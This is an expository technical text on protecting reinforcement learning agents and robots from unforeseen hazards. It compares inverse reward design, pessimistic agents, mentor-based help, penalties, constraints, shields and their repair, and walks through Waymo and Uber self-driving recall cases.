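Let φ count the features of a route, such as the number of steps on dirt, grass or lava, and let the true reward be w·φ, where w gives each feature a weight. The designer supplies approximate weights, w̃, after considering a training environment, M. The agent infers

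P(w | w̃, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w) × P(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of the weights, and φ̃ is the average feature count that the designer's reward produces in training. A higher β means more trust in the designer, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other rewards would have done.

If there was no lava in training, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero. The weight on lava then has no effect on w·φ̃, or on Z(w), so the designer's choice provides no evidence about it. Lava could be terrible, harmless or wonderful. An agent that reads the reward literally takes the weight it was given, which may be zero, and drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent draws a sample of plausible weights and plans for the worst:

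best route = the one that maximises Σ min w·φ(sₜ)

The sum is over the steps of the route, and the minimum is over the sampled weights. Suppose the sampled weights for lava are −5, 0 and 5, and a shortcut across one lava tile saves 2 points. At worst the shortcut is worth 2 − 5 = −3, so the agent goes around the lava.

In the experiments, the training maps contained only dirt and grass besides the target, and 5% of each test map was lava. The new agent entered lava much less often than one that followed the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements per tile. Every agent did much worse when a classifier first labelled each tile as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. A shield makes the same kind of error when its camera has no category for a sleeping person.

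Identifying the worst case also requires a reference point for each plausible reward function, because adding a different constant to each function's values can change which one gives the minimum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average experience in training worked best. With this reference point, the agent falls back on routes like those it would have taken in training, which works if the new environment has such routes.

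Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method assumes the reward was correct in the training environment. If someone slept on the floor during testing and the reward led the robot to pass close to their head, the agent would infer that the designers wanted this. The method also requires the true reward to be among those the agent considers plausible, which is unlikely if the agent can represent rewards only as simple sums of poorly chosen features.

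### Pessimism with a mentor

Planning for the worst can cover the behaviour of the world as well as the reward. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, published in 2020, Cohen and Hutter define an idealised agent that considers many models of its environment. It keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability passes a level β, and chooses the policy with the best worst case:

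max over policies of ( min over remaining models of expected reward )

Take an event that has never happened, such as the robot vacuum driving over a power cable. One possible model matches the real world until the robot does this, and then predicts no reward ever again. Past observations can't count against this model, because it has made the same predictions as the true one so far. Suppose these are the only two models left, and the pessimistic one began with a hundredth of the true one's probability. That ratio hasn't changed, so β = 0.995 is enough to keep the pessimistic model in the set, and the agent avoids the cable.

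Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if nobody has named that kind of event in advance. The proof requires the agent's set of models to include both the true world and an alternative that predicts very low reward after the event. The agent also needs more pessimism for events that are more complicated to describe. No real computer could run this agent in full.

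Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand control to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls towards zero. The mentor can still cause the event. If the mentor does so without losing reward, that refutes the pessimistic model, and the agent is then free to cause the event too.

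Plaut, Zhu and Russell study when an agent should ask in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). They let μₜ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, and the agent tries to maximise the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

A product suits irreparable harm because small risks add up, as they did with the probabilistic shields.

The first result is that, in general, an agent either has to keep asking the mentor for help on a fixed share of steps forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, and the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones, then both the rate of questions and the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor approach zero as the run gets longer.

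The agent is only being compared with the mentor, so the mentor has to act safely. If the mentor doesn't know that a cleaning fluid gives off poisonous fumes, the agent can match the mentor perfectly and still poison someone. The agent also has to recognise when a situation is new, which requires a measure of similarity that separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. A robot that compares camera images may find a person under a blanket so similar to a rug that it applies the mentor's answer about rugs.

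### A price, a budget and a veto

The same count of irreversible changes can produce quite different behaviour depending on how designers use it. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that breaks a vase to save time with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Suppose each broken object counts as one irreversible change. The omelette needs three eggs and is worth 50 points, and the short cut through the vase is worth 2 points.

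| Use of the measure | Rule | Omelette | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 points per irreversible change | Makes it | Goes round |
| Budget | At most 4 irreversible changes per run | Makes it | Breaks it |
| Veto | No irreversible changes | Refuses | Goes round |

The penalty works here because the omelette is worth more than 15 points and the short cut less than 5. It would fail if the short cut were worth 6. The limit fails because changes within it are not penalized, so the robot uses all of it. With a limit of 3, the vase would survive only on days with an omelette. The veto protects the vase however valuable the short cut becomes, but it makes the robot useless as a cook.

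Designers can also adjust a safeguard's strictness while the agent works. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) use a penalty similar to Turner and colleagues' and adjust its weight much as Lagrangian training adjusts its multiplier. A harm that nobody measures therefore doesn't raise the weight.

Seo and colleagues compared a reward penalty for unfamiliarity with a filter that blocks actions with high disagreement. They trained a robot on standard and varied blocks with the penalised reward r − 0.5u, and it failed in 63% of attempts on the standard blocks and 95% on the varied ones. Adding the filter reduced these figures to 26% and 36%, but the robot ran out of time much more often, in 33% and 23% of attempts instead of 1% and 0%. These results favour the filter, but the researchers report only one penalty weight, and a heavier penalty might have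 done better. The filter also had failure labels that the penalty did not use.

An irreversible change is often the goal of the task, which is a reason to penalize such changes rather than forbid them. A veto makes more sense for unfamiliar actions, provided that the fallback action is safe, because an unfamiliar action is seldom the only way to do a job and the agent's estimate of its reward is unreliable anyway.

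### Where the stand-ins and harm come apart

Unfamiliar, irreversible and harmful are separate properties. An event can have any one of them without the others:

| Event | Unfamiliar | Irreversible | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot vacuum drives onto a new kind of rug | Yes | No | No |
| It sucks up dust | No | Yes | No |
| It bumps a sleeper's head, as it often did in training | No | No | Yes |

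A filter based on disagreement may block the first event, and a penalty on irreversible change discourages the second, even though sucking up dust is the robot's job. Neither gives the robot a reason to avoid the third if the sleeper recovers.

The experiments produced false alarms of this kind. Seo and colleagues' car sometimes left the mapped area when it swerved around the obstacle. The area outside was safe but unfamiliar, so the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the disagreement penalty there. They could do this because they already knew the area was safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their agent would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava.

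How often a filter misses harm depends on who collected the data. The recordings in Seo and colleagues' first car test all came from safe driving, so the unfamiliar region was also the dangerous one. If the car had often driven through the forbidden region and nobody had labelled this as a failure, the same filter would have treated the region as familiar and let the car in. Unfamiliarity is therefore most useful as a sign of danger when careful people or policies produced the data, even if they never recorded which hazards they were avoiding.

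Nearly all these safeguards would fail to stop the car that soaks pedestrians. If it drove through puddles throughout its training, its networks make similar predictions about the splash. Wet clothes dry, so the splash makes no state permanently unreachable and barely hinders other goals. If the designers' reward sent the car through puddles at full speed on the test route, inverse reward design treats that behaviour as approved, and a pessimistic agent has plenty of precedents for it. A mentor who slows down for puddles would give the car a reason to do the same, but only if the car consults the mentor at a puddle.

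## Learning about a hazard after the first harm

After an unforeseen hazard has done damage, people can try to prevent a repeat, but first someone or something has to notice the harm, find its cause and change the safeguard. The harm is easier to notice when the person affected can complain, as a soaked pedestrian can.

Noticing a harm depends on feedback, which Saisubramanian and colleagues warn is expensive to collect and may be late or biased. Late feedback also makes the cause of the harm harder to find. Suppose the robot vacuum takes route B past the sleeper in the morning and route C in the afternoon, and the sleeper complains in the evening. A program that attributes each complaint to the latest run would record a cost for route C, the only route without a hazard.

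An agent that learns from penalties or costs automatically links a harm to earlier actions as it updates its estimates. This works well for a fall, which the robot's sensors register at once, but badly for a complaint that doesn't arrive until evening. With a shield, people have to find the cause and write the new rule. They are slower, but they can watch a video or question the sleeper. With a learned blocker, people correct its training examples instead of writing a rule, which took 20 minutes in the Road Runner experiment.

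### The three routes after a complaint

Suppose the designers trace the complaint correctly and record a cost of 1 on route B, the same as on route A. The returns are still 10 for A, 8 for B and 5 for C. The robot's behaviour now depends on the safeguard:

| Safeguard | Route | Expected return, before any penalty | Runs near the stairs | Runs near the sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 | A | 10 | 100% | 0% |
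| Constraint with limit 0.5 | A or C, equally often | 7.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Shield against the stairs only | B | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Shield against both hazards | C | 5 | 0% | 0% |

The penalty now applies to B as well and lowers its value to 5, the same as C's. A is still worth 7, so the robot goes back to the stairs on every run. Recording the second hazard has removed the protection against the first. A penalty of 3 was large enough while an unpenalised route returned 8, but the only unpenalised route left returns 5, so the penalty would now have to be above 5.

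Under the constraint, the multiplier was 2 before the complaint. At that weight, A is worth 8, B is worth 6 and C is worth 5, so the robot at first takes A every time. Its expected cost is then 1, twice the limit, so with a step size of 1 the multiplier rises by 0.5 per round and reaches 5 after six rounds. A and C are then both worth 5, and B is worth 3, so the robot can meet the limit by taking A and C equally often. The designers didn't have to work out a new weight, but for six rounds the robot passed the stairs on every run. If they had frozen the policy before the complaint, it would not have adjusted.

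The sleeper is safe under the penalty and the constraint only because A returns more than B at the same recorded cost. If B returned 11, it would be worth 8 after the penalty, and the robot would keep going past the sleeper. Under the constraint, it would take B and C equally often. Giving each hazard its own limit may not help either. With a limit of 0.5 for the stairs and 0.5 for the sleeper, the robot can keep taking A and B equally often, as it did before the complaint. To keep it away from the sleeper, the designers would have to set the sleeper's limit to zero.

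The complaint has no effect on the shield until someone edits the specification. The robot then takes C from the next run on, without causing more harm or needing more training. The return per run is 3 points lower with C than with B. The new rule also closes the route when nobody is lying there, unless the shield's model includes the person.

If the sleeper never complains and no sensor detects the contact, none of these changes happens, and the robot keeps passing the sleeper as often as before.

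### Complaints as a learned penalty

A complaint concerns one event, but a car that soaks someone at one puddle will come to others. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, propose a way to generalise from feedback. The agent collects examples of harmful and harmless actions and trains a model that predicts the penalty in situations nobody has commented on. It then plans again:

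minimise the expected penalty for side effects, subject to V(π) ≥ V* − δ

V(π) is the expected task reward of policy π, V* is the highest possible task reward, and the slack δ is how much of that reward the user is willing to give up. This reverses the usual constrained MDP, because the limit applies to lost task reward instead of harm, and the agent reduces harm only as far as that limit allows.

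Suppose the robot vacuum has a shield against the stairs, so that only B and C remain. The paper's algorithm compares the best task reward with and without the harmful actions, here 8 and 5, so avoiding the sleeper requires a slack of 3. If the user allows only 2, the robot keeps taking B. Because the method puts the task first, Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend it for harm that is undesirable but not critical to safety, which would include a splash but not an injury to the sleeper.

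They tested the method on simulated grids where a robot pushed a box across rugs or a car drove through puddles. Driving slowly took twice as long per step, and splashing a pedestrian carried a larger penalty than an ordinary splash. The researchers compared several forms of human feedback:

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Gives a number for each of many randomly chosen actions | People find it hard to give accurate numbers |
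| Approval | Accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions | A rejection doesn't show how severe the harm is |
| Corrections | Watches the agent, stops it and names a better action | Someone has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | Performs the task a few times | The agent learns nothing about situations the person never entered |

Corrections needed the fewest examples. Exact penalties and strict approval also greatly reduced side effects after 500 examples, but demonstrations didn't always, even when the agent had more of them. When side effects were avoidable, the slack required was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task, so the agents gave up little to avoid them.

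The results were worse when the researchers removed puddles and pedestrians from the car's description of its situation and left only its speed. Driving fast then drew complaints only some of the time, and the car had no way to tell when it would. A complaint can therefore close a specification gap only if the agent can represent what the complaint is about.

People can also change the surroundings. In a second method, which the paper calls environment shaping, a person considers changes such as moving a table or removing a rug, and picks the one with the highest value of

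reduction in the penalty for side effects − cost of the change

The person then tests the change and undoes it if the agent can no longer do its task within the slack or if side effects don't fall. For example, the sleeper could shut the bedroom door while the robot is cleaning. The robot doesn't have to learn anything about people, so this works even if its sensors can't detect them.

### Learning constraints from demonstrations

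People often avoid a hazard without being able to write down a rule for it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is meant to infer the rule from their behaviour. If a person always steers the robot vacuum along C, although A and B have higher returns, a constraint on A and B would explain the choice. But that constraint would not show whether the person avoided B because of the sleeper or a rug beside the sleeper. Several sets of constraints usually fit the same demonstrations, so these methods look for the smallest set.

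Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, avoid this choice. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, doesn't infer a set of constraints. It trains a classifier to estimate φ(s), the probability that a state belongs with those in the demonstrations, and in essence replaces the reward with

φ(s) · r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) · log φ(s)

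The logarithm is zero when φ is 1 and becomes more negative as φ falls. For example, an action that earns 1 point is worth about 0.15 in a state with φ = 0.5 and about −1.97 in a state with φ = 0.1. The algorithm also discourages the agent from giving an unfamiliar state a higher value than the demonstrated state it is matched with, so the agent is less likely to move far from what people did in pursuit of a large reward.

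The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The agents received the ordinary reward but no information about costs. The table compares SafeQIL with the same underlying learning algorithm without any safeguard:

| Task | Cost, no safeguard | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, no safeguard | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
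| Circle within boundaries | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced cost by 30% to 93%, but the human demonstrators had zero cost and earned more reward in three of the four tasks. Their demonstrations showed that the tasks had safe solutions, which the algorithm only partly recovered. An earlier method that, unlike SafeQIL, infers constraints did better on the circling task, with a cost of 5.5, but its cost on the first task was 63.0, higher than with no safeguard.

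More demonstrations didn't fix this. When Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four or eight times as many, most methods generally performed worse. They suspect the demonstrator's habits changed between recording sessions, so the data paired similar situations with conflicting actions.

After an accident, designers want the robot to change its habits. But if the old recordings show people steering it close to the sleeper, the classifier will still treat that part of the floor as familiar. Designers would have to remove those recordings as well as add new ones, so they would still have to find the cause of the harm.

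### Repairing a shield's specification

A program can also edit a shield's specification. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* uses specifications with two parts, assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the agent. The shield has to keep the guarantees only while the assumptions hold. One of the paper's examples is a pump in a mine, with two guarantees:

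G(high water → X pump on)
G(methane → X pump off)

The specification has two guarantees, one to prevent flooding and one to prevent an explosion. It also assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action can satisfy both guarantees, and the original shield's behaviour is undefined.

The repair has four steps:

1. A checker compares each observation with the assumptions and pauses the agent when one fails.
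2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. A second program checks whether some strategy can still keep all the guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, the learning program weakens the guarantees until such a strategy exists.

For the pump, the repaired guarantee requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane:

G((high water ∧ no methane) → X pump on)

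The paper proves that every run satisfying the old guarantees also satisfies the new ones. The method therefore relaxes the specification and never adds a prohibition, so it couldn't have produced a rule about the sleeper. The shield can still become stricter in practice. For example, if the robot vacuum slides two tiles on a waxed floor, the method weakens the assumption that it slides at most one. The new shield then brakes earlier, though the rule against falling hasn't changed.

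Logic alone doesn't determine which guarantee to weaken. The program could also have resolved the conflict by letting the pump run in methane whenever the water is high, which would risk an explosion. A person can read the repaired rules and check such a choice, but the system applies the repair without waiting for that check.

In the pump experiment, the researchers trained agents while the original assumption held and then let high water and methane occur together. They scored every agent against the repaired guarantees. The agent with the adaptive shield always met them. The agent with the original shield met them throughout training but failed every test. Two constrained algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, also met them in training but succeeded in only about 1% of tests.

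The constrained algorithms did better in Seaquest, where the submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast below a certain level. They never ran out of oxygen but played so cautiously that they scored only about 20 points. The adaptive shield also prevented the submarine from ever running out, and it scored about 59. A shield that engineers had repaired in advance scored about 76, and the unrepaired one failed every test.

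In both games, a broken assumption triggered the repair, so the repair could begin before any harm. For example, a robot that slides two tiles in the middle of the hall breaks an assumption without falling. Passing the sleeper breaks no assumption, so it would not trigger a repair.

### A wider margin after a surprise

Until the repair is ready, the shield's predictions are unreliable. The filters that Fulton and Platzer designed in 2018 respond to a failed prediction by lifting restrictions. Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023), in *Fear Field*, do the opposite. Their method widens the forbidden area around every known hazard by the size of the prediction error:

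width of the margin = distance between the predicted and the actual position

If the robot vacuum should have moved one tile but moved two, the shield adds a margin one tile wide, which also keeps the robot off the tile beside the stairs. Meanwhile, the program collects 1,000 observations and retrains its model of the robot's movements. The margin disappears once the model has correctly predicted 800 steps in a row.

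The test used a 10-by-10 grid with 16 holes. After 350 runs, the floor became slippery and each action moved the robot one tile further. Later, the floor returned to normal. Over 50 trials, the probability of reaching a hole was 0.77% without a shield, 0.0156% with an ordinary shield whose model also updated, and 0.00179% with the wider margin. In 60% of trials with the wider margin, the robot never fell into a hole.

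The extra caution slowed learning because the robot had to find new paths that avoided the margins. In two trials, it never settled on a working policy after the floor returned to normal. Its model had not updated properly, and the robot kept repeating the same movement, so it gathered no useful data to correct the model.

These figures come from a world with no randomness, where one unexpected slide is clear evidence that something has changed. On a real floor, the robot might occasionally slide further than predicted by chance, so the designers would have to decide how large an error should widen the margin. The first unexpected slide also has to happen away from the stairs, because if it happens on the last tile, the robot falls before the margin widens.

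The designers supply the map of holes, and the method never adds one, so the sleeper gets no margin at all.

### Repairs to self-driving cars

Public records on self-driving cars document this process, including which part failed and what the company changed. None of the cars described here was a pure reinforcement learner, so the records are not a comparison of penalties, constraints and shields.

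In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Bus and Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash. The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined a crash was imminent, the situation exceeded what its specified response could handle. The human fallback also failed because the safety driver was watching a video, according to Fortune (2019).

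The main faults were therefore in perception and prediction, which made this a model gap, and neither fallback compensated for them. Uber later told investigators that its new software would have recognised the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. That is good evidence that the repair covers this accident, but it doesn't show how the software would handle a different one.

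Waymo's repair after a much smaller crash shows why this matters. In May 2024, one of its cars hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. The company's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
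- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was no other object nearby that the car would have avoided.

Hitting objects was a known danger, but the map was incomplete and the damage score was too low, so this was also a model gap. The low score worked much like a predicted cost that is too small. Waymo updated the software and the map on all 672 cars within 16 days of the crash. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a blog post, notes that the filing doesn't explain how reviews, simulation and road tests missed the low score. This may be partly because the crash required all four conditions at once, since a car driving down the middle of the alley would have passed the pole safely.

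Waymo's repair for poles didn't cover every similar obstacle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes a later recall over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. That recall applied to all software before a release in November 2024, five months after the repair for poles.

Two sensible rules conflicted in a case involving school buses, as they had with the mine pump. Waymo's cars should stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but they should also avoid getting in the way of buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on because their software classified them as being in its way. The new predictions exposed a flaw in the specification,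 which let the rule about keeping out of the way override the rule about staying stopped.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on September 22, 2025. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, finishing about eight weeks after the first known event. By then the cars had received 12 citations, though there had been no collisions. The update made the cars prioritize staying stopped for a bus over keeping out of its way.

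On November 9, 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had been adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the month in which Waymo said it had finished the repair. The inquiry is meant to establish whether the update failed to fully remove the original fault or the cars had other reasons for passing buses.

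Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo replied that its cars had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a car gets a citation only if someone records and reports the violation, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a count of every stop the cars made for a school bus.
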